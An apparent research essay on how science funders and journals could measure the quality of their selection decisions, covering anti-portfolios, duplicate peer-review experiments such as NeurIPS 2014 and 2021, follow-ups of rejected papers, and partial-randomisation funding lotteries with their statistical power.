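Averages over thousands of applicants may hide the few rejections that mattered most, which an anti-portfolio is meant to find. The idea comes from the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners, which publishes a list of companies it could have backed but didn't, including Apple, Google, Facebook and Tesla. Each entry names the partner who had the opportunity and explains, often jokingly, why that partner passed. In their 2022 essay *A Vision of Metascience*, Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu propose that every science funder, university and journal keep a similar list. In the same passage, which is reproduced in *Unusual social processes that could be (or are being) trialled today*, they suggest that an outside group could compile one if the funders refuse.

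Stuart Buck has been collecting possible examples of good projects that funders rejected for the Good Science Project. Ardem Patapoutian, who won a Nobel Prize for work on how the body senses touch, wrote that reviewers rated the first application to test whether a protein called PIEZO2 was the touch sensor in the bottom half, and the funder rejected it. Leroy Hood, who invented the automated DNA sequencer, said that the NIH gave the early proposals some of its worst scores ever, and that private money paid for the work instead.

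Mario Capecchi won a Nobel Prize for gene targeting, a way of altering chosen genes, but it is debatable whether the project belongs in an anti-portfolio. Reviewers of Capecchi's 1980 NIH application advised against the gene targeting, and the NIH funded the application for its other aims. Capecchi spent most of the grant on gene targeting anyway. Four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." They had misjudged the idea, but the NIH's money paid for the work.

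These accounts come mostly from the scientists themselves, years later, so a serious list would check them against the funder's files. One of Buck's entries needed correcting. It quoted the chemist Carolyn Bertozzi saying that NIH reviewers would have laughed at a proposal for one of her discoveries. An NIH employee pointed out that the agency had funded her earlier, Nobel-winning work and that the quotation was about a newer project. The quotation also described a hypothetical reaction rather than an actual rejection.

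Even a perfectly accurate list of rejected breakthroughs can't show whether a funder chooses badly. Suppose the NIH declines about 40,000 applications a year. If one in 10,000 of these led to a breakthrough, the list would gain four entries a year, or 40 in a decade, and the panels could still be choosing far better than a lottery. Hood's sequencer is on Buck's list because someone else paid for it, but the list leaves out ideas that died when funders rejected them.

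Buck therefore proposes a comparison group. Independent scholars would compile the missed successes and other applications from around the same time, and obtain the original proposals, scores and reviewers' comments for both groups. They would then check whether anything in the files could have distinguished the missed successes at the time. If nothing could have, the funder was unlucky and has no lesson to learn.

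For example, suppose reviewers had called 60% of the missed successes too ambitious. If they had said the same about 60% of the declined proposals that came to nothing, the criticism would not help a funder identify missed successes. If they had said it about only 20% of those, it would be three times as common among the missed successes, and a funder might want to treat it as a reason to look again, though the gain would be modest. If one declined proposal in 100 turns out to be a success, only about three in 100 of the "too ambitious" ones would be. Whether these proposals are worth funding would depend on how valuable the three successes are.

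The comparison group for declined proposals that later succeeded should include declined proposals that failed, because otherwise nobody could tell which criticisms were sound. The two groups should also match on field, year and type of grant, since reviewers' habits and funding rates vary. Ideally, the people reading the old files wouldn't know which projects had succeeded, to avoid outcome bias.

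### Getting access to unfunded applications

Most of this research depends on records that funders keep private. Buck and Christopher Marcum report in Issues in Science and Technology (2025) that when Congress asked the US National Academies to evaluate the NIH's small business grants, the NIH refused to provide the review scores, citing confidentiality. The Academies complained in 2023 that the NSF had also withheld applicant data that it was legally required to share. Buck and Marcum have heard from researchers who got access only by letting the agency veto their publications.

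Buck and Marcum want agencies to give qualified researchers the abstracts and scores of all applications by default, without a veto. The main objection is that competitors could steal unfunded ideas. They reply that a dated public record would help applicants prove that an idea was theirs. They cite the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers post study plans in advance, which reports no known case of a plan being stolen. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers choose what to post there, and those with the most to lose may post nothing.

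The legal position on releasing application records is mixed. In 1974, a US appeals court held that an academic scientist's research design is not a trade secret, but that case concerned projects the government had already funded. In 1981, another court found that releasing the names and addresses of unsuccessful applicants would intrude little on their privacy. George Kurzon had requested them to test whether NIH reviewers were biased against unorthodox proposals. However, courts have also treated reviewers' advice as privileged, which is a problem for anyone who wants to score a panel, because they most need the reviewers' scores and comments. Buck and Marcum argue that agencies could still release these in anonymous form.

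A few funders have published unfunded proposals with the applicants' permission. According to the Good Science Project, applicants agreed in 67 of 167 cases at a Dutch fund in 2021, and in 137 of 172 at a fund run by the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. Neither scheme continued. Voluntary disclosure also biases the sample, since people are probably less willing to show a hasty proposal. The public database Open Grants has 290 proposals, of which contributors listed 65 as unfunded. By comparison, the NIH receives over 50,000 research project applications a year.

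Controlled access would avoid both problems. The US Census Bureau lets outside researchers use confidential data after background checks and training, and Buck and Marcum suggest the same for grant applications. In December 2024, the NIH announced a pilot programme that would give researchers who study science access to internal data "if appropriate".

Funders can also do some of the analysis themselves. For the replication by Traag and colleagues, each of the six funders used a shared script to match its own applicants to a publication database, and found 97% of the funded applicants and 95% of the unfunded ones. To protect privacy, the funders passed on only totals and averages for each applicant. These data allowed a comparison of citation rates across more than 100,000 applications, but not a search for individual papers that a panel should have predicted.

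## Duplicate review committees and rejected manuscripts

A rejected paper provides much better evidence than a rejected grant proposal, because the paper already exists. Its authors can send it to another journal the next day, and if that journal publishes it, anyone can count its citations. It is also fairly easy to have a second committee judge the same paper. For these reasons, most of what researchers know about selectors' mistaken rejections comes from conferences and journals.

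However, reviewers of a finished paper can see its results and a funding panel can't, so the figures for papers probably overstate how well a panel could do.

### The NeurIPS experiments

In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the review process for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They sent 166 submissions, about 10% of the total, to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. They split each paper's reviewers at random into two groups and didn't tell either group about the other.

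| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Papers on which two lotteries would disagree | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| The same share for two lotteries | 73.8% | 77.3% |

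The lottery figures assume that each committee accepted papers at random at the average acceptance rate. In 2021, the committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, or 22.7% on average. The chance that the first accepted a paper and the second rejected it would then be 0.227 × 0.773 = 17.5%. The reverse is equally likely, so they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers, or about 310. The real committees disagreed on 203, about a third of the way from a lottery to perfect agreement. A fair coin toss for each paper is a poor comparison because it would accept half the papers, and it would produce disagreement on half of them.

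About half of the accepted list would change (50.6%, or 203 split papers out of 401 total acceptances). Early accounts of the 2014 experiment gave a higher share. John Langford, for example, estimated about 60% in Communications of the ACM, apparently by using the conference's overall acceptance rate of 22%. The two committees accepted 26% of the duplicated papers, which lowers the share to about half.

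The table slightly understates disagreement in 2021 because it counts 118 of the 882 papers as agreement when their authors had withdrawn them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the other 764, compared with 38.7% for two lotteries. Some authors wrote careful replies only to the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, which may have pushed the two decisions apart. This probably had little effect, because only 50 papers had author comments on just one copy.

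The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. These figures directly measure a committee's reliability, and they fall within the 0.50 to 0.65 that Hesselberg and colleagues found for grant reviews. By the square-root rule, a committee's validity can be at most about 0.76. A paper usually had four reviewers, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives a single reviewer a reliability of about 0.25, which is also similar to the grant figures. Reviewers don't seem to agree much more about finished papers than about grant proposals.

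### What the committees disagreed about

Committees agree much more about which papers are bad than about which are best. *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Hannah Bast's 2018 test of this at the European Symposium on Algorithms. Two committees of 12 people judged the same 51 papers. Their accepted lists overlapped by 58%, compared with 24% if both had chosen at random. One committee found 20 clear rejects and the other found 17, and neither considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects. But one committee rejected four of the nine papers that the other thought were clear accepts.

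The same thing happened at NeurIPS in 2021. One committee picked 29 papers for the two most prestigious kinds of presentation and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. This is partly because small errors in the scores matter more when fewer papers are chosen. Under the normal model, two committees that agree as well as these did overall would share about six papers at that level, and two committees choosing at random would share about one. The actual overlap was lower than six, but the numbers are too small to show that reviewers are especially bad at recognising the very best work.

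After the decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and received responses about 99 of the 203 papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the member said the paper was borderline. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some of the remaining disagreements were about facts, such as an error in a proof that only one committee noticed.

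Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, split the 2021 reviews into separate criticisms. Only 34% of one committee's criticisms also appeared in the other's reviews. The researchers used an AI model to check the verifiable criticisms against the papers, and it classed 18% as clearly refuted. That figure may be too high because the model read the final versions, in which authors may already have fixed the problems. Still, much of the disagreement seems to come from reviewers noticing different things, which more reviewers would help with, rather than from different opinions about the same facts.

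### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

No major conference seems to have repeated the duplicate-committee experiment since 2021. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) calls the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran a large randomised trial in 2026, but it tested rules on whether reviewers could use AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of rule had almost no effect on decisions.

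Researchers have instead simulated second committees, using the public scores from another machine learning conference, ICLR. Huang estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of decided papers each year from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. These estimates may be too low, because the same method predicted 21.9% disagreement for a conference like NeurIPS 2021, where the true figure was 26.6%.

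Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that a second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the papers that were accepted in 2023, but only 47% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews came out in November 2026. A lottery with the same acceptance rate would have picked 32%. On a scale where 0% is a lottery and 100% is perfect agreement, agreement fell from 36% to 22%. The NeurIPS committees of 2021 were at 35%.

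The two results are compatible because Huang used final scores, while Arbuzov and colleagues used the scores reviewers gave before any discussion. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores up to 2025. Most of the drop in the latest year came from changes to the process rather than from the papers or the reviewers. The number of reviewed papers more than doubled to 40,458, the number of reviews per paper fell from four to about three, and the rating scale went from six levels to four. With so few possible average scores, about a fifth of the simulated papers tied at the acceptance line.

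### Agreement without accuracy

Duplicate review measures consistency, so we can't tell from it whether either committee was right, but it does set a minimum on how often they were wrong. If every paper has a correct decision, exactly one of the two committees was wrong on each of the 203 split papers, which makes 203 errors in 1,764 decisions, or about 12%. Both committees could also have been wrong on some or all of the 679 papers on which they agreed.

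Anything that makes reviewers copy each other will raise their measured agreement without improving their choices. At ICLR, reviewers often raise their scores when they see that others scored a paper higher. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this pattern of changes on the 2025 scores, without giving reviewers any new information about the papers. The correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. A paper belonged there if a very large number of reviewers would have ranked it that high, so the simulation can't detect errors that the whole field shares. Real discussions also sometimes correct mistakes, which the simulation leaves out.

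AI reviewers make this problem more pressing because they agree with each other more than human reviewers do. *APRES* (2026) reports a test modelled on the NeurIPS experiments, in which committees of AI models were more consistent than the human ones. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, compared up to eight AI models with the human reviewers of 1,404 conference submissions. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of the human reviewers, so a panel of eight did only as well as about three people. Even together, the models missed between a third and a half of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. A funder that replaced its panel with AI models and ran a duplicate review with other AI models would probably get similar results, but shouldn't be reassured by them, because the models may share the same errors.

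### What happened to the rejected papers

Seven years after the 2014 experiment, Cortes and Lawrence followed up the conference's papers to check the committees' judgments, and reported the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations. They also traced the rejected papers, more than a third of which appeared in other high-quality venues, and found that those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

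Range restriction exaggerates this contrast, because the accepted quarter covers a much narrower range of scores than the rejected three-quarters. Under the normal model, a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions would fall to about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. But the conference accepted about 400 papers, enough to detect a correlation of 0.15 more than 80% of the time. Cortes and Lawrence's result is some evidence that the accepted papers' scores contained little information about their later impact.

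The best-known study of journals, by Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (Physics Today, 2014) reports that the editors rejected 722 without review and accepted 62. Other journals later published 757 of the 946 rejected papers. On average, papers rejected without review were cited less than those rejected after it, and papers with worse reviews were cited less than those with better ones. But the 14 most-cited papers had all been rejected, 12 of them without review.

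The journals accepted none of the top 14 papers, but they accepted only 62 (7.6%) of the 819 papers that eventually appeared somewhere. A lottery would have been expected to catch only one of the 14, and would have missed all of them about a third of the time. If the journals' decisions had a validity of 0.3, however, they would have caught about three under the normal model and missed all 14 only about 2% of the time. The journals were therefore probably not much better than chance at spotting the most exceptional papers, even though publication in a famous journal should have helped the papers they chose. Reviewers outside medical journals may do better, since Li and Agha found that NIH review scores predicted exceptional papers better than ordinary ones.

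Economics provides far more data. Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, estimate a correlation of about 0.2 between a paper's later citations and what journal editors knew about it beyond the referees' recommendations. Papers that all the referees wanted the journal to pursue also received many times more citations than papers that all of them thought it should definitely reject.

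Card and DellaVigna found that, among papers with similar referee reports, those by authors with eight recent publications in major journals received two to three times as many citations as those by authors with none. One explanation is that people cite famous authors too much. To test this, Card and DellaVigna asked economists to compare pairs of published papers in their own field, one by a prolific author and one by a less prolific author, and say how many citations each deserved. The economists thought the prolific authors' share of citations should be only 2% lower than it was, with a standard error of 5%. Card and DellaVigna conclude that referees and editors hold prolific authors to a higher standard, and that the journals lose citations as a result.

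This may be a deliberate policy of giving newcomers a chance. If so, scoring the editors by citations would count the policy as a mistake. A funder with a policy of supporting new researchers would have the same problem, and should note the policy in its selection records so that later analysts can allow for it.

Authors also know things about their own papers that reviewers don't. In 2023, ICML asked authors who submitted several papers to rank them. Over the next 16 months, the papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations on average as those they ranked lowest, among both accepted and rejected papers. But before the NeurIPS 2021 decisions, the median author put the chance of acceptance at about 70%, when the true rate was about 26%. Co-authors of the same papers also disagreed about which was better around a third of the time. Authors may be better at ranking their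 own projects than at rating them, which is a reason to ask applicants for rankings.

### Three biases in following up rejected papers

*Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine* comes close to supplying the data a funder lacks on how its rejected projects would have turned out. It follows a 2013 sample of 983 papers rejected by the journal and counts a paper as successful if it received more than five citations between January 2014 and January 2015.

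| | Published by the journal | Rejected, published later | Rejected, never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five citations | 80 | 13 | ? |
| Five or fewer | 30 | 472 | ? |
| Total | 110 | 485 | 498 |

On these figures, the journal accepted 80 of the 93 known successes, or 86%, which would be extraordinary. But 91% of the rejected papers that were later published appeared in journals with a lower impact factor (average citations per article), where papers attract fewer readers. They also came out about seven months after the rejection on average, so many had less time to collect citations. Card and DellaVigna's estimate of how much publication itself adds to citations may not hold here, since the journals and fields are different.

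Comparing rejected papers with each other removes the effect of the journal's prestige, because none of them benefited from it. Card and DellaVigna found that papers rejected after review had about 80% more citations than those rejected without it, so the editors' first reading was informative. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a study of ecology journals, compared rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journals that eventually published them. The rejected manuscripts received on average only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the same journal. Prestige can't explain that gap, so it is fairly strong evidence that the rejected papers were weaker, or at least less interesting to other ecologists.

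Authors often use the reviewers' comments to improve a rejected paper before they submit it again, and the better version then counts against the reviewers who asked for the improvements. Nobody has a good estimate of how much this matters. Comparing the rejected draft with the published version would help, but journals rarely release the drafts.

The papers that never appear are the hardest to deal with, and how many there are depends heavily on the journal.

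| Journal | Rejected papers | Later found in print |
|---|---|---|
| Three medical journals (Siler, Lee and Bero) | 946 | 80% |
| Journal of General Internal Medicine | 331 | 73% |
| Intensive Care Medicine | 983 | 49% |
| Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics | 153 | 25% |

The last row comes from *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?*, and some of its missing papers may have appeared under titles that the search didn't find. Nature reported that the missing papers in the medical study had either vanished or changed radically.

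Leaving out rejected papers that were never published makes the rejects look better than they were, if the weakest papers are the ones that go unpublished. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* reports that papers accepted by the Journal of General Internal Medicine received 8.1 citations on average over three years, while the average for all submissions was 5.2 when unpublished papers were included. The rejected papers must therefore have averaged about 4 citations if unpublished ones count as zero, or about 5.6 if they are left out. But some unpublished papers may have been good ones whose authors gave up after the rejection, so counting them as zero could make the rejects look worse than they were.

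The 2021 NeurIPS experiment could avoid all three biases. Its organisers accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other found a fatal flaw. The conference published the 99 papers that both committees wanted and 199 of the 203 that only one wanted, at the same time. If the committees can recognise influential work, the 99 should by now have more citations per paper than the 199. With about 300 papers, the comparison would probably detect a validity of 0.3 but would easily miss one of 0.1. The reviews of all these papers are public, so anyone could run this comparison.

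## What funding lotteries measure

Near-miss comparisons separate the effect of a grant from the panel's judgment only for applicants close to the funding line. A funder that awards some grants by lottery, known as partial randomisation, can separate the two for a wider group.

More funders are turning to lotteries, according to Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026). A Chinese summary of the article, *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), reports that the Research on Research Institute has counted more than ten funders that use or have tested them, with 11 new cases since 2022. Awards range from a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million.

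### Three places to put the draw

The most cautious design uses chance only to break ties. The Swiss National Science Foundation first tried this with junior fellowships. Since 2022 it has used a statistical model to decide which proposals are too close to separate. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out the method:

1. The model splits each panel member's score, on a scale from 1 to 6, into the overall average, the proposal's true quality, that member's usual harshness or leniency, and random error.
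2. It then estimates the probability that each rival is at least as good as a given proposal. The proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. With three rivals and probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected rank is 2.6.
3. Each expected rank gets a range that has a 50% chance of containing the proposal's true rank.
4. The funder counts down the list until the money runs out, and the expected rank of the last affordable proposal becomes a provisional funding line. Proposals whose range crosses the line go into a draw. The funder accepts those clearly above it and rejects those clearly below it.

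Heyard and colleagues applied this to the fellowship round of February 2020, in which five panels discussed 79 proposals and could fund 32. In three panels, the model found a clear gap at the funding line and recommended no draw. The medicine panel could fund seven of its 14 proposals, and the model recommended funding the best five, rejecting the worst five and drawing two of the four in between. The science and engineering panel would also have drawn two out of four, so a draw would have decided four of the 32 awards in total. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that panels that decided for themselves when to use a draw also did so rarely, for only eight of 134 applications.

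The draws are small partly because the foundation wanted small draws. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% range a political choice, because lotteries are controversial. A 95% range would put many more proposals into the draw. Even that might be too narrow, because the model accounts only for disagreement within one panel, and two panels can disagree with each other even when the members of each agree. Wang cites an Australian study in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out if the funder had drawn different reviewers, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications would always have won funding.

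In the second design, every application that passes a quality threshold enters the draw. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are worth NZ$150,000 each for up to two years and support ideas that could transform a field. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Applicants submit six anonymous pages, and three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable. Applications with at least two yes votes enter the draw. A spreadsheet gives each one a random number, and the council funds them in ascending order until the money runs out.

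The New Zealand panels decide the outcome of far more applications than the draw does. Between 2013 and 2019, they declined 308 of 394 applications. The other 86 went into the pool for the draw, and the council funded 56 of them, so chance accounted for only 30 of the 338 rejections. In 2016 and 2018, the council had enough money to fund every application in the pool.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, adopted the same design in 2022 for its Small Research Grants. Its Fellows decide which applications are good enough, and about 60% pass.

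In the third design, the draw comes before the full review. Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, which funds new approaches to teaching, introduced it in 2023. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2024 round. The foundation received 6,033 summaries of up to 1,500 characters and drew 500 of the 5,792 eligible ones. Those 500 applicants could write a full proposal, and 461 did. Reviewers chose 152 of the proposals. Villum Fonden, the Danish foundation with the golden tickets, has also used a draw to limit the number of full applications in its last two rounds, according to Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods*.

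### The New Zealand trial

*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used the New Zealand draw to measure the uplift from a grant. The study followed 88 researchers from the pool for an average of 3.8 years and compared winners with losers using rate ratios. These divide the winners' rate of output by the losers' rate, so 1 means no difference. The ratio for publications was 0.95, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) of 0.67 to 1.39. For citations, it was 1.06, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.43.

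Doubling or halving a researcher's publications or citations would fall well outside these intervals, so effects that large are unlikely. But the intervals are consistent with anything from a 33% drop in publications to a 39% rise. A 20% rise would matter a great deal to a funder, and the trial was too small to confirm or exclude it. Judging by the width of the intervals, grants would have had to raise publications by about 70%, or citations by about 50%, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a 20% rise in publications would take about 700 researchers.

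In *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) wrote that they strongly suspected a lack of funding would hurt productivity and looked forward to New Zealand's results. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers on the New Zealand study, called its results inconclusive but an important proof of concept, according to HERC, the Oxford health economics centre that took part.

The trial may also have measured the wrong thing. It counted a researcher's output, which would include work unrelated to the proposal, and a grant of NZ$150,000 may be a small part of a laboratory's income. Unsuccessful applicants could look for money elsewhere, which would shrink the difference between them and the winners. The scheme exists to support untested ideas with unpredictable results, so one success in 50 might justify it without noticeably raising the average number of papers.

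### Who applies when chance decides

The British Academy's trial is much larger, and most of the evidence so far concerns who applies. 冯 reports that applications rose from 643 in 2022 to 1,257 in the 2025–26 round. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) checked whether the lottery caused the rise by comparing it with the trend in applications to two of the Academy's fellowship programmes. They estimate that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year. Applications rose in every demographic group they analysed, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers.

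According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made 13% of applications and won 11% of awards before the lottery, and made 19% and won 17% after it. Their share of awards rose mostly because their share of applications did. Before the lottery, an Asian applicant was about 83% as likely to win as other applicants, and afterwards about 87%. If the figure had stayed at 83%, their share of awards would still have risen to about 16%.

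Because the draw is random, the remaining gap must have arisen when the Fellows applied the quality threshold, unless it is due to chance. It could reflect bias or a real difference in the applications, and the lottery results can't distinguish between the two.

A slightly larger share of awards also went to people outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or without an institution (87% compared with 85%). Ken Emond, who runs the Academy's research grants, thinks many scholars had not applied before because they assumed that researchers at leading universities would take all the money.

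The Academy has extended the trial to 2028. Its grants last up to two years, so the first three years were too short to collect results. The British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2026) gives the first outcome data: an average of 2.5 publications per award, six activities to share the findings, and £17 of further funding for every £1 invested. The report gives no figures for applicants who lost the draw, so readers can't tell from it how much of this would have happened without the grants.

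The Academy probably has enough applicants to measure the effect of funding. It made 456 Small Research Grants in 2025–26. If 60% of the 1,257 applications passed the threshold, about 750 would have entered the draw and about 300 would have lost. Comparing the winners with the losers would detect an uplift of about 0.2 standard deviations in a single year, and pooling several years would reveal smaller effects.

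Losing applicants now learn whether they failed the threshold or were unlucky in the draw. Emond says that many of the unlucky ones use this when they apply to other funders. If that helps them win money elsewhere, the comparison will understate what a grant is worth to someone with no alternative. It will still be correct for the Academy's own decision, since its rejected applicants can go elsewhere.

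### What a draw leaves untested

A lottery among shortlisted proposals measures uplift, but not how well the panel chose the shortlist. Suppose two panels each shortlist 40 of the same 100 proposals and draw 20 winners, and years later someone scores all the results out of 100.

| | Average result, panel A | Average result, panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted and won the draw | 75 | 60 |
| Shortlisted and lost the draw | 65 | 50 |
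| Declined by the panel | 40 | 50 |

In both cases, the winners beat the losers by 10 points, so the draw gives the same estimate of uplift. But panel A shortlisted much better projects than it declined, while panel B's shortlist was no better than a random selection. An evaluation based only on the draw would treat the panels as equal.

Conversely, Li and Agha point out in the paper reprinted by Science in the Classroom that a grant may help a researcher keep a laboratory running even if the reviewers did a poor job of identifying the best applications.

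The three designs measure uplift for different projects. Tie-breaking measures it for proposals near the funding line, much as a near-miss comparison does. A draw above a threshold measures it for the whole shortlist. In the German scheme, only 152 of the 500 applicants drawn received money, so any difference between drawn and undrawn applicants is diluted to about 30% of the grants' effect. Dividing that difference by 0.30 gives the average uplift among the projects that reviewers chose, provided that writing a full proposal has no effect itself. Luebber and colleagues studied costs, gender and satisfaction, and did not compare the results of drawn and undrawn applicants.

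To test the selectors as well, a funder would have to add three things.

The cheapest option is to follow up everyone who didn't receive a grant, and compare shortlisted applicants who lost the draw with applicants whom the panel declined. Neither group received the funder's money, so it can't explain a difference between their results. In the table, this comparison separates panel A (65 against 40) from panel B (50 against 50). If the panel's scores have a validity of 0.3, the shortlisted losers should do about 0.48 standard deviations better than the declined applicants. With 20 losers and 60 declined applicants a year, three rounds would probably be enough to detect that difference. However, the comparison shows only whether the panel can recognise projects that do well without the funder's money. It may also overstate the panel's skill if being shortlisted helps the losers win other grants.

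The second addition is to record full scores for the applications in the pool. New Zealand's panel members vote only yes or no, so an analyst could at most compare applications that had three yes votes with those that had two. Full scores would allow a better test of validity than the usual one on funded projects, because the winners of a draw are a random sample of the pool instead of its top scorers. In the earlier example, an analyst needed about 370 funded projects, or 19 rounds, to confirm a validity of 0.3 using only the 20 top-scoring proposals in each round. If the funder drew its 20 winners from the top 40, the correlation between their scores and results would be about 0.17 instead of 0.145, and 13 rounds would be enough. If the scores also predict the losers' results equally well, including the losers would cut this to seven.

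Finally, the funder would have to give some grants to proposals below the threshold to learn how much declined projects would have gained from its money. If it moved two of its 20 grants to proposals drawn at random from the 60 it would normally decline, its average gain over a pure lottery would fall from 0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations. If grants helped shortlisted projects 0.2 standard deviations more than declined ones, a funder this small would need about 120 rounds to confirm it. A funder as large as the British Academy, giving 50 awards a year to applications below its threshold, could do it in about five and a half years.

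Giving money to applications that reviewers have turned down would be hard to defend in public. New Zealand could start with applications that got one yes vote out of three, which would be easier to justify but would reveal nothing about those that got none.

### Testing a panel against a draw

A more direct way to test selectors is to compare the projects a panel picks with projects picked by lottery. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) sketches such a trial for a British programme that funds studies of medical treatments. After outside reviewers had removed the unfundable applications, a computer would randomly assign each remaining one to the usual committee or to a lottery. The funder would then compare the two sets of funded projects. This measures the committee's judgment, because both sets receive money and only the way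 of choosing them differs.

Stafford and colleagues calculate that the trial needs 132 funded projects in each set, or 264 in total, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the two sets. If one application in five succeeds, that takes 1,320 applications. In their example, the funder's panels see 180 suitable applications a year, so allocating the grants alone would take 7.3 years. If the outcome is benefit to patients, the final data would arrive about 17 years after the start. The trial itself might cost only about £1 million, since the funder would be giving out the grants anyway.

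Even this may be optimistic. After reviewers have removed the weak applications, a committee that funds one in five of the rest needs a validity of about 0.29 to beat a lottery by 0.4 standard deviations. If its validity is 0.17, the figure calculated above for a shortlist, it would beat the lottery by only about 0.24 standard deviations, and the trial would need around 730 funded projects and 20 years of applications.

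Stafford and colleagues therefore recommend that several funders cooperate. They also suggest "shadow experiments" for outcomes that are known as soon as decisions are made. For example, a funder can test whether its panel picks fewer women than a lottery would by simulating the lottery thousands of times on the same applications, while still using the panel to make the awards. This costs almost nothing, but the funder can't learn from it how the unfunded projects would have turned out.

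### The case for lotteries, and what they cost

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, make the best-known case for replacing the final ranking with a draw. They argue that reviewers can weed out infeasible or badly conceived proposals but can't rank the good ones, citing their reanalysis of NIH scores, among other studies. They conclude that the present system is effectively already a lottery, but one influenced by reviewers' biases. Under their proposal, if the NIH could afford to fund 10% of applications, reviewers would pick the best 20% to 30% and a computer would choose among them at random. Unlucky applicants could enter the next draw four months later without rewriting their proposals.

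Supporters of funding lotteries expect them to reduce bias against women, minorities and new investigators, save money on panel meetings, and make rejection easier to bear. Lotteries would also reveal how many good proposals go unfunded, which might persuade politicians to spend more.

The main objection to funding lotteries is that they discard what reviewers know. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a draw among everything above a threshold may fund a weak proposal and reject one that is clearly better. Wang's study of rejected conference papers gives some idea of the loss. If the conference had accepted 1% more papers, the best-scored rejects would have ranked about 11 percentile points higher in citations than rejects drawn at random. That probably overstates the loss from a real lottery, because Wang's hypothetical draw included all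 the rejected papers, even the worst.

The normal model shows how much the results depend on where the draw takes place. The table assumes that a funder makes 20 grants from 100 proposals and that reviewers' scores have a validity of 0.3. The last column shows the number of rounds needed to detect a grant uplift of 0.4 standard deviations.

| Design | Gain over a pure lottery (standard deviations) | Share of the panel's gain kept | Rounds needed to measure uplift |
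|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the best 20 | 0.42 | 100% | Impossible without a draw |
| Fund the best 16, draw 4 of the next 8 | 0.42 | 99% | 25 |
| Draw 20 of the best 40 | 0.29 | 69% | 5 |
| Draw 20 of the best 60 | 0.19 | 46% | 4 |
| Draw 50 for review, fund the best 20 | 0.29 | 69% | 12 |
| Draw 20 of all 100 | 0 | 0% | 3 |

Swiss-style tie-breaking by lottery loses almost none of the panel's gain, but measuring uplift that way would take a generation. Fang and Casadevall's scheme would keep between 66% and 80% of the gain. If the scores have a validity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, every gain in the table shrinks by two-thirds, and so does the loss from using a draw. Fang and Casadevall's argument depends on how low the validity is, and the studies of funded projects disagree about that.

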